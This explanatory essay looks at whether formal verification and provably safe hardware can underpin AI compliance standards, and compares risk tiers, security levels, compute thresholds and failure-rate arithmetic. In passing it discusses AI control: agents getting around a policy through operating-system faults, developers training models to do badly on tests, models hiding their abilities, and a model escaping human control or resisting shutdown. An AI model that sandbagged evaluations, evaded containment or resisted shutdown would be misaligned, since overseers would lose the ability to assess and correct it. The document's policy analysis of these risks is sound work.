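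Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, raises different objections in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He likes formal verification but thinks some papers claim too much for it. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He welcomes verified software tools but argues that they are no substitute for "working on AI safety". Ordinary software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks and will still face their risks. He also doesn't expect AI to remain a mere tool, since a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action.

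Omohundro has replied to both. He argues that engineers can design systems to be provably safe, so nobody has to verify arbitrary programs or large neural networks. They would place a simple gatekeeper between an unverified AI system and the machine it controls. The AI system would have to supply a proof with each proposed action, and the gatekeeper would check the proof. For DNA synthesis, he envisions a biosafety board listing the permitted sequences, so that engineers would only have to prove that the machine makes nothing else. He wants infrastructure that AI systems cannot subvert, which would be useful even if nobody could verify the systems themselves.

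This is a much better basis for a standard, but a weaker claim than the one the critics attacked. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would not produce a virus unless the design was "provably safe for humans". A list replaces that proof with the board's judgement. The board could approve a harmful sequence by mistake, or a customer might join permitted fragments into a forbidden sequence. Dickson's argument about simulating bodies no longer applies to the narrower version, because the machine doesn't have to predict what a sequence does. Hatfield-Dodds's argument about neural networks still applies, because a gatekeeper limits what a network can do to the machines behind it but leaves the network's other risks in place.

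Another of Dickson's objections applies even to the narrowest property. Someone who checks a proof about a machine still doesn't know whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He concludes that any such guarantee would need intensive and continuous physical inspections. The hidden capacitor and the attacks on server memory support his conclusion, so a standard could not replace inspectors with proofs.

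AI agents usually act through a framework, an ordinary program that turns a model's output into actions such as sending a file. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified a simple framework called PocketFlow. They modelled the AI as a procedure that may return any action, then proved that the framework allows only effects that its policy permits. The proof therefore needs no assumption about the model's training or intentions. It covers only effects that pass through the framework, so a fault in the operating system could still let an agent bypass the policy.

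The policy also has to be good. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, highlights an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the whole task. The survey also found that when rules are automatically translated from ordinary language into logic, the resulting formulas are usually well formed but often don't mean what the original rules meant. A checker would accept proofs about the wrong rule without warning, so people would have to review AI-written specifications closely.

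### The framework of Guaranteed Safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro are also among the 17 authors of a more general version of the idea. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of methods with three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
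- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

In one example, an AI system manages a data centre. The specification would cover customers' contracts, legal limits on computing and protection from intruders. The world model would describe the shared hardware and the barriers between customers.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. A world model can be an opaque simulator trained on data (level 1), a set of causal models fully audited by experts (level 3), or a model verified as a sound simplification of the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from no quantitative guarantee (level 0) through informal tests (level 1) to a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure (level 9) and a proof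 short enough for people to read (level 10). The framework therefore accepts some guarantees that fall short of certainty, whereas the chip in the 2023 proposal would accept only proofs.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model just moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers. A world model can include its own uncertainty, they point out, and they give a simple rule for doing so. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

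> (1 − ε)^n

With an ε of 1 in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000, so a system that acts for a long time needs an extremely accurate model. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, which is especially hard when an attacker is looking for situations in which the model is wrong.

One proposal is to model human behaviour as a set of possible responses instead of a single prediction, with a proof that covers every response in the set. This better reflects how unpredictable people are. But if the set is wide enough to be realistic, hardly any chatbot answer would be provably harmless, because somebody could misuse almost any of them.

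The paper also argues that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less persuasive, because an attacker's model has to be right about only one plan, while a defender's has to be right about all of them. The attacker's model may also be impossible for people to audit.

Proponents' best argument for a world model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. seL4 listed its assumptions, so auditors knew where to look for faults. That is a good reason to write a model down, but it doesn't justify calling the result a guarantee about the world.

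A hardware standard avoids much of this dispute because proving memory isolation requires a model of the chip and its attackers, but not of biology or society. Dalrymple and colleagues expect designers to combine strong models of engineered parts with weaker models of people, and a standard could limit its proofs to the engineered parts.

### Does a missing proof mean a flaw?

Tegmark and Omohundro argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that a safety property that has no proof can be violated, which would make proofs necessary as well as useful. But the theorem guarantees a violation only in some mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms, and that structure may not match the real machine.

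A safe chip can lack a safety proof because the axioms describing it are incomplete. Suppose that, under the axioms, a counter either stays the same or increases by 2 at each step, and the safety property is that the counter never reaches 7. No proof exists, because the axioms don't give a starting value, and a counter that starts at 1 can reach 7. If the real chip always starts at 0, its counter is always even, and no attacker can make it reach 7 by the permitted steps. Once an engineer adds the starting value to the axioms, the proof is easy.

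A proved property can also fail on the physical chip. Suppose the engineer has the proof, and an attacker lowers the chip's voltage until the counter increases by 1. The counter can now reach 7 even though the proof is still valid, because the proof doesn't cover what the formal model omits. The attacks on memory chips and server enclosures exploited such omissions.

Real computers are finite, but this only partly removes the limits on verification. Checking every state of one fully described machine could in principle settle any safety property. But a standard might call for a single proof that covers chips with any amount of memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem to this kind of question. The theorem implies that no proof system can prove every statement that is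 true of all finite structures. A standard could reduce this problem by certifying programs for named chips.

Checking every state is impractical even for a device with only 300 bits of memory, which has 2^300 states, or about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle shows that there is not always a shortcut. For some programs with a time limit, a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program to that limit.

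For any sound checker, he also constructs a harmless program that the checker must refuse. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Because the checker is sound, it can never certify the program, so the program never finds a certificate and never performs the forbidden action. Without a time limit, every sound set of rules leaves out a safe program roughly as long as the rules themselves.

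Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps caught all the unsafe programs he could classify. These were toy programs, so the figures don't carry over to real software. But they fit Omohundro's reply, because a developer whose safe program is refused can usually rewrite it so that it is easier to prove safe.

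The completeness argument therefore supports only the conclusion that refusing unproved programs is a sensible precaution against a capable attacker if safe alternatives are available.

### Which properties people can state

| Property | Formal statement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A program uses only its own memory | Available now | Timing, and what the program computes |
| A device starts only signed code | Available now | Whether the signer made a good decision |
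| A training run stops at 10^26 operations | Available once the standard defines how to count | How capable the model is |
| Data goes only to approved addresses | Available now | What the messages say |
| A device works only in one country | Simple to state, but needs a trustworthy location measurement | Who uses the device, and for what |
| A DNA sequence is safe to make | By proxy: a permitted list | Mistakes in the list |
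| A model is not dangerous | By proxy: computing power or test scores | Better algorithms, and models that hide their abilities |
| A self-driving car is safe | By proxy: driving rules and distances | Situations the rules don't foresee |
| A chatbot never deceives anyone | None that people accept | |
| A system does no harm | None that people accept | |

The properties available now are narrow but valuable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for isolating sensitive processes, controlling access and limiting data theft. Dalrymple and colleagues add AI hardware that stops working after a set time.

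A limit on computing power can be stated exactly as a count of operations, but the count matters only as a rough proxy for what a model can do. A developer held to 10^26 operations has a strong reason to find methods that achieve more with each operation, which would make the count a less reliable proxy. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A standard should therefore state what each proxy is meant to track, who must review it, and when.

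"Does no harm" is harder to specify. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal causal definitions of harm, but people disagree about borderline cases. Whether advice is harmful can also depend on many facts about the recipient. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule against advice that the AI system "believes" to be harmful, but this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Dickson points out that requiring truth is not enough, because a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that any specification of harm must be incomplete, and proposes physical limits that don't depend on software.

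The problem exists even between computers. A proof can show that a program resists attack, because it has to cover only the program's own code and inputs. To show that the program never damages another computer, the proof would have to cover every machine the program can reach, including undiscovered faults that a permitted, ordinary-looking message might trigger.

Pérez-Acle offers a useful test for the wording of a requirement, which is whether a finite record can settle that a program met it. A finite record can settle whether a program sent a signed attestation before it began work, and nothing the program does later can change that. But no finite record can settle that a program will never do something, so some compliant programs will always lack a certificate. For a "never" rule, a standard can accept that some compliant programs will be refused, as proof-carrying code does, or require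 hardware that blocks the forbidden action when a program attempts it. Either method suits memory isolation. A compute limit is easier to enforce during the run, as FlexHEG would.

### How a voluntary standard could become binding

Contracts are the quickest way to impose a compliance standard. Chip makers and large cloud companies could impose one on their customers, as the card networks do with payment terminals and Nvidia does with its tracking software. But an owner who has already paid for a chip may need nothing more from its maker, unless the chip requires a licence that must be renewed regularly.

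A government could also make the standard a condition of its own purchases (*procurement*). It would then pay part of the cost of developing compliant chips, which makers could also sell to others. But the government might lose interest, as the United States did with highly assured operating systems, and private data centres could still buy chips that don't comply.

In *type approval*, an authority examines one design and then allows the maker to sell every unit built to it. Europe approves tachographs this way. The method suits chips because one expensive examination can cover a million devices, provided inspectors also check that the factory keeps to the approved design. Makers would need a quick way to get small changes approved, since a new chip design can become outdated while an authority is still examining it.

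Law has the widest reach. The 2023 paper proposes putting the legal duty on hardware providers. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes making it illegal to have AGI without provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. The duty on hardware providers would fall on a fairly small number of companies, while Tegmark's ban would apply to every developer and require a legal definition of AGI.

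A legislature can leave the technical details to a recognised standard, as the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does, so that experts can revise them without a new law. But under this approach, as under that act, the legal duties can take effect before the standard is ready.

The best route to adoption depends on who benefits from the property. Cloud customers want memory isolation because it protects their secrets, so contracts and procurement could spread it without much resistance. Few owners would pay for a chip that limits their own training runs, so that kind of limit has to be required by law or attached as a condition to something owners cannot do without. A national law applies only within the country and to foreign makers who want to sell there, so a global limit would need an agreement between the states that make the chips and those that buy them.

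## How strictness could be set by risk

A device that runs only programs meeting the specification for their risk level needs somebody to choose the level. Tegmark and Omohundro call for "risk-commensurate specifications" and name a few priorities, but they give no method for grading everything else. A standard could set the level in four ways:

| Basis for the level | What the regulator has to judge | Where it is in use or proposed | Main weakness |
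|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of a failure | How bad the result could be | Aircraft and railways | Someone has to foresee the failure |
| Strength of the attacker | Who would try to defeat the control | Smart cards, protection of AI models | A strong attacker doesn't always mean great harm |
| Capability of the AI system | What the system can do | Proposed tiers for AI | Developers may not know, or may hide it |
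| Amount of computation | How many operations the training took | EU and US state laws | It is a poor guide to harm |

On its own, a chip can measure only computation. An authority would have to judge the other three and write the results into the device's licence.

### Tiers by capability

Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The tiers in Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) depend on how many of three properties an AI system has to a high degree:

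- Autonomy: it carries out long tasks or complex actions without much human oversight.
- Generality: it handles a wide range of tasks, including some for which nobody trained it.
- Intelligence: it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in Risk Tier 1 (RT1). OpenAI's language model o3 is also general, so it is in RT2. Anthony Aguirre, another of the institute's founders, uses almost the same triggers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* but wants different evidence.

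| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before release: Future of Life Institute | Before release: Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration | A numerical limit on the risk of major harm | A safety case with such a limit, and independent audits |
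| RT3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Formal verification of control, security and a permanent off switch | A safety case showing that the risk is below a limit and that the system meets similar specifications |
| RT4 | Over 10^27 FLOPs to train, or 10^20 a second to run | Prohibited | Prohibited until countries agree otherwise | Prohibited until countries agree otherwise |

The two versions differ most at RT3. The institute wants a proof that the system will never resist being turned off. Nobody can currently prove this about a large neural network, so the requirement would in effect ban AGI built from one. The institute hopes that AI will soon write verifiable programs to replace such networks. Aguirre would accept a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. A developer could write one for a neural network, though the regulator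 would have to decide whether to believe the claimed limit on risk.

The boundaries between tiers are also open to argument. The AI agents that wrote most of xv6's proof worked on long, expert-level tasks, and the models behind them handle many other subjects, so a regulator could reasonably put the agents in RT3. Their developer could reply that they belong in RT2, which doesn't require a formal proof, because two researchers had to correct them constantly.

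A more serious problem is that the number of properties doesn't measure how much harm a model could do. A model that designed viruses better than any expert, but did nothing else, would be in RT1 with AlphaFold. Its developer could train it without telling anyone, even though designing a virus is the first step in the terrorism scenario that Tegmark and Omohundro take from the Center for AI Safety.

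### Levels by attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, grades the protection of a model's *weights* (the numbers it learns in training) according to who might steal them. The grades draw on interviews with about 30 experts.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Independent layers of security | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
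| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | Multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Not specified | Security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | Restricted software for any contact with the weights |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network, formal verification of key hardware |

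RAND offered these levels as benchmarks rather than a standard, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An SL5 certificate would therefore show that a company had taken certain measures, but not that they work.

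In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun turning the top level into a standard, with help from security staff at AI companies. Their first draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and adds requirements to a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same approach until AI data centres have their own standard. A catalogue like this can be used for very different levels. For example, NIST (2026) assumes only a "moderate" impact in a draft outline for systems that use predictive AI.

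The SL5 draft requires accelerators that handle the most valuable models to check a signature on all the code they run, down to the small routines that make up a workload. Buyers must test a sample of accelerators to confirm, for example, that they reject unsigned code. Tamper protection must cover the computing circuits and memory, because data is unencrypted there during use. The draft comes closest to requiring proofs of programs when it suggests running only routines that have been verified as unable to leak data, alone or in combination.

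However, the draft protects an AI company from outsiders, whereas a compliance standard has to stop the company itself from breaking rules. Under the draft, the company approves its own code, decides which models need protection and certifies its own buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list this self-certification as an open question. It may be good enough for a company guarding its own property, but it would be worthless against a company that wanted to break a rule. The hardware could serve both purposes if someone other than the company held the signing keys.

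Grading security by attacker also leaves open what deserves protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to research ideas that improve AI, and leaves each organisation to decide which ideas to protect. Another option is to base the security level on a model's capabilities, as Anthropic did with its AI Safety Levels. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under level 3, which listed the attackers its security should withstand and those it need not. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

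### Thresholds by computation

Legislators have preferred to set strictness by the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10^26 FLOPs and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. New York has passed a law with the same threshold. None of these laws requires a proof or caps the computation a developer may use.

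In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre calls computation a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He still wants hard caps, because regulators can measure computation and preventing runaway superintelligence needs an unambiguous limit. The EU's threshold is softer and mainly determines who has to make the first argument. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is harmless, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model as risky.

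Computation has a practical advantage over capability because a developer can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

### From a tolerable risk to a failure rate

If a regulator can say how often a catastrophe is tolerable, it can calculate how reliable a control must be. Suppose the limit is one catastrophe in a million years. A DNA synthesis machine receives one request a year for a lethal virus, and fulfilling it would cause the catastrophe. The control may then fail on at most

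> (1 catastrophe ÷ 1,000,000 years) ÷ (1 request per year) = 1 request in 1,000,000

The strictest level in IEC 61508, SIL 4, goes no lower than 1 failure in 100,000 demands. This control would have to be ten times more reliable than that, with at most 1 failure in a million. By Ladkin and Littlewood's rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 million realistic requests without a failure.

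Two weaker layers seem to offer an easier route. The design software and the synthesis machine could each check the request, and each check might fail once in 1,000 requests. About 3,000 tests would support that figure for each layer. If the failures are independent, both layers fail on 1 request in 1,000,000, as required. But suppose 1% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a dangerous sequence that somebody wrongly put on the permitted list both layers use. The probability that both fail becomes

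> 0.01 × 1/1,000 + (0.99 × 1/1,000)² ≈ 11 in 1,000,000

That means a catastrophe about every 91,000 years. Even if only one failure in 1,000 had a shared cause, the combined rate would be twice the limit. Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem.

Thiergart and colleagues require two network encryptors from different suppliers to reduce shared failures, but this does not help if both devices enforce the same faulty rule. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers of verification as only "largely" independent.

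A large number of devices changes the calculation again. Suppose 100,000 chips each fail dangerously, by running a forbidden program, once in 100 million hours. That is the limit for SIL 4 in continuous use. With 8,760 hours in a year, the total is

> 100,000 × 8,760 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 9 failures a year

Whether nine failures are too many depends on how many chips it takes to cause the harm. Nine chips are too few to train a frontier model, but one could be enough to run a small model that designs toxins. A single design flaw could disable the controls on all 100,000 chips at once. For a limit on training runs, the probability of a shared flaw therefore matters much more than each chip's failure rate.

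### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

These examples treat failures as random. A proof checker might wrongly accept only one program in 10^18, and nobody would come across such a program by accident. But an attacker who found one could submit it every time, and the checker's probability of failure against that attacker would be 1. Similarly, anyone who knew the right numbers could trigger the Pentium's division bug at will.

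An attacker changes the other figures too. One dangerous request a year may become thousands once a method works. An attacker who has defeated the first layer will then study the second, and so may defeat both even if they rarely fail together by accident.

Persistence helps as well. RAND estimated the feasibility of each kind of attack for a single operation, and warned that the overall chance of success rises with the number of attempts. If one operation has a 5% chance, 20 independent ones have

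> 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The leading states that SL4 is meant to stop can mount more than 100 such operations a year.

Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini's formula for aircraft software gives the probability that the software runs without failing. It combines p, the probability that the software has no fault, with f, the probability that faulty software fails on a given use. Once an attacker knows how to trigger a fault, f is 1 and the probability of running without failure falls to p. Years of trouble-free operation may show only that f is small in ordinary use. A proof increases p for the kinds of fault it covers, and an attacker cannot reduce p by searching harder. This is the best reason to demand proofs for a device that faces a determined attacker.

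Unlike a proof, an attack-potential grade estimates the effort needed for physical attacks that a laboratory has tried. A regulator can compare this estimate with an attacker's resources. But nobody can convert a grade into a probability, and two devices that score 31 points each don't provide 62 points of protection together, because the same experts and equipment might defeat both. RAND points out that costs can also mislead, because a state reuses its tools and staff. An attack that would cost a newcomer $500,000 to develop may cost a state very little.

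### A three-level illustration

A standard could assess the harm and the attacker separately, then combine the two. The scheme below is an illustration, and no regulator has adopted it. It uses California's definition of a catastrophe: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| Worst plausible harm | A stranger on the network | Someone with brief access to the device | The owner or a state |
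|---|---|---|---|
| Losses for the owner and its customers | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Harm to other people, short of a catastrophe | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Catastrophe | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 |

Each level includes the requirements of the one below:

| Level | What the device must enforce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memory isolation and signed software | The maker's tests and a published list of assumptions |
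| 2 | Approved programs only, with attestation | Proofs of the kernel and checker, and attacks by an independent laboratory |
| 3 | Limits and licences that the owner cannot change | Proofs down to the circuit, two separately written checkers, samples taken apart and regular inspections |

Suppose a laboratory workstation with one GPU controls a DNA synthesis machine. At about 10^15 operations a second, the GPU would take more than 300 years to reach the EU's threshold, so a rule based on computation would not cover the workstation. But it belongs in level 3, because misuse could cause a catastrophe and the attacker might be a member of staff.

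Few laboratories could afford level 3 for every computer. A cheaper solution is to apply it to the synthesis machine, because that is where a program can cause physical harm. The machine would refuse any sequence not on a permitted list, whatever the workstation sent. The workstation could then drop to level 1, unless it ran a design tool whose results somebody could take to an unprotected machine elsewhere.

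A cloud company rents an accelerator chip to different customers by the hour. A fault might expose hospital records or help a criminal attack other computers, and the possible attackers include maintenance staff. These risks suggest level 2. But another customer could rent 10,000 of the same chips the next day to train a powerful model, which might require level 3. The company could load a stricter specification within minutes but could not add tamper-resistant enclosures overnight.

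The physical protection should therefore be strong enough for the most dangerous use the licence permits, while the specification can match the current use. A licence could also prevent chips with weak enclosures from joining large clusters. Keep the Future Human gives the example of requiring regular permission from a remote authority for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 1,000 Nvidia H100s.

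**A frontier training cluster.** The owners of 100,000 accelerators may have a strong motive to break the rules, and a government might help them do so. If a catastrophe is plausible, the cluster is in level 3. No accelerator on sale could pass, and Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Until suitable chips exist, a regulator could prohibit such clusters or rely on inspectors and external monitoring. Weakening level 3 so that today's chips pass would be worse than either option, because the certificate would then overstate the protection they provide.

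The scheme also has a weakness in the cluster's case, because the harm depends on what the trained model will be able to do, which nobody knows in advance. The amount of computation could provisionally trigger stricter rules before training, and capability tests could decide the level of strictness afterwards.

### Who decides what is tolerable?

Tegmark and Omohundro leave this decision to society. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, national authorities would approve a company's estimate only if the risk were below "authorized levels", but the institute doesn't propose a figure. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published an example of a developer's safety framework, based mainly on the EU's code of practice. The framework includes a step for deciding whether to accept a risk. Developers know their systems best, but they should not set the limit alone, because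 they keep much of the profit from a dangerous model while other people bear most of the harm.

Aviation regulators derived their limit from past accidents, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. It is also hard to tell whether a given limit is strict. A one-in-a-million yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone equals about 8,000 expected deaths a year. If 20 clusters each had that probability, the combined probability would be about one in 50,000 a year. A regulator should therefore set a limit for all the clusters together and divide it among them.

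National borders complicate the choice. The institute would give every country a say over systems available there, but only the developer's country would approve the training. A model stolen during training, or one that escaped human control, could harm countries that had no say in whether it was trained.

### How levels change as AI improves

Suppose better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, well below the thresholds in California and New York. Keep the Future Human says regulators may have to lower caps for this reason. Faster chips create the opposite problem, because a fixed limit on operations per second would eventually cover small clusters or even single GPUs. Aguirre accepts that computation might become largely irrelevant, in which case regulators would have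 to judge capability or risk directly.

Hardware changes much more slowly than models. Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers must request security features while manufacturers are still designing a chip, years before anyone can test the models it will run. Their task force wants AI companies to prepare early enough to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A compliance standard could similarly require strong enclosures and protected clocks in all new data-centre chips, then tighten the specification by update when tests reveal a dangerous capability. Owners would pay for some protection they might never need, but without it they might have to replace millions of chips.

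### The incentive to be classed low

A lower level saves money, so makers will look for ways to qualify for one. Boeing's classification of an MCAS failure as merely major allowed the 737 MAX to rely on a single sensor. Under an attacker-based scheme, a chip maker could declare physical attacks out of scope. Under a capability-based scheme, a developer could train a model to do badly on tests, or sell it as a passive assistant that customers can turn into an agent with a short program. Aguirre's definition of autonomy in Keep the Future Human covers this last case because it includes systems that people can easily make autonomous, but the institute's definition doesn't include them.

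Computation is easier to count, but developers could still manipulate the count. A developer could train a large model, then use its answers to train a small one (*distillation*) that stays below the threshold. Aguirre would count the large model's training towards the small one's total. But he would not count trial models that a person discards, so a developer could train many candidates just below the threshold and keep the best.

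The same incentive can also improve safety. Aguirre wants developers of systems strong in all three properties to be liable for harm even if they were not at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems would qualify for a "safe harbour" and face only ordinary liability. Companies would then gain by building less dangerous systems, as long as they changed the systems and not just the labels. To claim the safe harbour, a developer would generally need an agency or accredited auditor to approve a safety case, but credible estimates would be enough for a claim based on low computation.

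A regulator could also place the burden of proof on the maker. RAND mentions applying security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed. Similarly, a standard could put every covered device at the highest level until its maker justified a lower one. The licence would include the reasons for the lower level, so a workstation rated level 1 because it had no connection to a synthesis machine would lose its licence if somebody connected one.
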